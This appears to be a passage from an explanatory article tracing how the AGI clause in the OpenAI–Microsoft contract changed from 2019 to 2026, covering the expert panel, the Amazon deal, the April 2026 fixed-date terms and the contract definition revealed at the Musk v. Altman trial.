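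OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't convert by New Year's Eve. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September, which Microsoft announced in three sentences, and a final agreement on 28 October.

Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. Its old claim on profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion, so on paper the new stock was already worth more than the old claim could ever have paid, unless Microsoft's cap was also rising each year. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's own stock at about $130 billion and wrote that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the old waterfall, the nonprofit would have received most of its money only after investors had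 reached their caps.

### The panel

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. A verified declaration would also have hurt Microsoft much less than a board vote could have before. According to OpenAI's summary of the terms, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies didn't specify the guardrails.

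AGI would still have made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, along with the right of Azure, its cloud business, to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). OpenAI would also have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's research, which were due to end in 2030 anyway.

"Research" here meant the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models, but not the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running them. So Microsoft could have kept a working copy of an AGI while losing access to the methods for building the next one.

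One potentially large exception was that research also included models OpenAI meant only for internal use. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they will "define what that means" when they get there. Such a system might be OpenAI's most valuable model, but if OpenAI kept it for its own staff, Microsoft would apparently have lost its rights to it once the panel verified AGI.

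Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay under a limit on computing power, which was well above what leading models needed at the time. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thought the panel was an improvement because leaving the decision to OpenAI's board had been a huge conflict of interest. But he doubted that any panel could define AGI when the companies couldn't, and he asked who would be on it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had named no members and published no criteria.

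Two weeks before the deal, *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals* (Levine, 2025) described finance as "time travel". A company borrows today against the widgets it will sell later, and this works partly because the bank has people who understand widgets. The column was about OpenAI's other transactions, not the AGI clause, but the comparison shows that the panel lacked this kind of expertise, because nobody had ever seen the AGI its members were supposed to understand.

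A lot of money would also have depended on the panel's answer. If OpenAI had been selling $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, each year's delay in verifying AGI would have cost OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI therefore had a strong incentive to want panellists who would readily verify AGI, and Microsoft to object to them. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, called the arrangement "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

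As the companies described it, the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. If OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it, neither Microsoft nor the panel had any stated way to start the process. Musk had complained about this failure in 2024. The new terms made it less likely, since a declaration would now save OpenAI money without cutting off its largest backer.

### No change in February

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that follows Microsoft, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents.

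The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing had changed between them. Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, and Azure would still host every "stateless" API call (one the model answers without any memory of earlier calls), even if the call came through Amazon. According to OpenAI (2026), the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were also unchanged.

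The companies didn't include the definition, so it isn't clear whether the profit test had survived the end of the return caps.

Another contract may now include an AGI condition. The Daily Star notes that part of Amazon's investment could reportedly depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. This condition is less troublesome, because a stock market listing would also satisfy it.

### Dates instead of AGI

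The February position lasted two months. Microsoft made some noises about disputing the Amazon deal, according to Directions on Microsoft, but didn't sue. On 27 April the companies announced new terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they normally appear on Azure first.
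- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list, and neither version contains the term AGI. The argument that the clause was dropped therefore depends heavily on the phrase about technology progress. Willison read the phrase as ending the clause, but added the qualifier "as far as I can tell". Field (2026) was more certain, arguing in The Verge article *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI". She also wrote that the panel was gone and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI.

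They are right about nearly all of it. Under the terms in place since October, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. AGI could no longer end an exclusive licence, because the licence had stopped being exclusive, and it could no longer end the revenue share.

Research may be an exception. Under the October deal, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030. The April announcements cover "models and products" and don't mention research. The companies described the new deal as an amendment, so terms they didn't mention may still apply. If this one does, the panel still has a role, and AGI still has a small contractual effect for a few more years. But the companies may equally have dropped the term without announcing it.

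| Terms | Who decides | What AGI would end | What survives AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board, with a reported profit test that needed Microsoft's agreement | Microsoft's licence to the AGI, and perhaps the revenue share | Microsoft's capped share of profits, and probably its rights to older models |
| October 2025, reaffirmed in February 2026 | OpenAI declares and the expert panel verifies | Exclusivity, research rights and the revenue share | Model and product rights through 2032, and Microsoft's stock |
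| April 2026 | Nobody, unless the research term remains | Nothing the companies have announced | A non-exclusive licence through 2032, capped payments through 2030, and Microsoft's stock |

### What each side got for it

For Microsoft, the fixed dates removed the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI in 2027, convince the panel and stop paying. They also removed Microsoft's best outcome, in which the panel never verified AGI and OpenAI kept paying indefinitely, since the revenue share had no end date under the October terms. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in exchange for a guarantee that the payments would end and a limit on their total.

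Both companies could now forecast the payments by estimating OpenAI's sales through 2030 and taking a percentage. Under the old terms, they also had to guess when unnamed experts would agree that a machine outperformed humans at most work.

The bigger trade was over exclusivity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in return for no longer paying OpenAI a share when it resells them. Heath thought OpenAI had wanted computing power from Amazon and others more than "whatever AGI meant". This seems right, because by then declaring AGI would mainly have let OpenAI sell through other clouds and stop paying Microsoft. OpenAI got the first immediately and an end date for the payments, without having to convince anyone that it had built AGI.

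OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to go public, and an unusual contract is more of a problem when outside investors have to value it. Levine had written about the move toward going public a few weeks earlier in a column called "OpenAI Is Almost Public". According to the summary in *Reader Digest* (2026), the column covers a private funding round of $122 billion, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion. More than $3 billion of the money came through channels close to ordinary savers, such as banks' wealth desks and exchange-traded funds. OpenAI had once told its investors to think of their money as a donation, which would be a hard way to sell a fund to savers.

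In June, Levine (2026) wrote in *AI Builds Some Pyramids* that the founders of AI companies don't want to surrender control to outside investors or boards, partly because all tech founders love control and partly because they think the technology is too dangerous to fall into "the wrong (BlackRock's) hands". He was writing about AI founders in general, but the second reason is close to the one behind the AGI clause, with Microsoft in place of BlackRock. OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, but the contract no longer keeps AGI from Microsoft, though Microsoft can't have it exclusively.

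### The definition comes out in court

On the day the companies announced the April terms, jury selection began in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Microsoft's rights had bothered Musk for years. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a May 2023 text message in which he worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". His lawyer arranged to inspect the documents at OpenAI's office.

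The trial made one of those documents public. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item in The Verge, reports that the exhibits included the companies' 36-page contract from 2019, which defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

That is the charter's definition, except that the charter has "systems" and the contract has "a system". A lawyer could argue that the difference matters. Under the charter, a collection of specialised programs might count as AGI if together they did most jobs better than people, whereas the contract seems to require one system that can do it all. Microsoft and OpenAI could have spent several years and a great deal of money disputing whether a thousand copies of a model, each working on a different task, are one system or a thousand.

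The exhibit can't confirm the $100 billion test, which reportedly came from the 2023 agreement. The trial also produced no ruling on what counts as AGI. According to Dechert (2026), the law firm that represented Microsoft, on 18 May the jury found that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were not liable and that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed all the claims.

The 2019 definition would have been no easier to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman introduced with "Welcome to the AGI era". In the launch demonstrations that Parekh describes, the model drafted a tax return and laid out a circuit board. People are paid to do both, but these tasks are a small part of all paid work. Someone would have had to compare the model with accountants, nurses and plumbers, and then decide how many occupations counted as "most".
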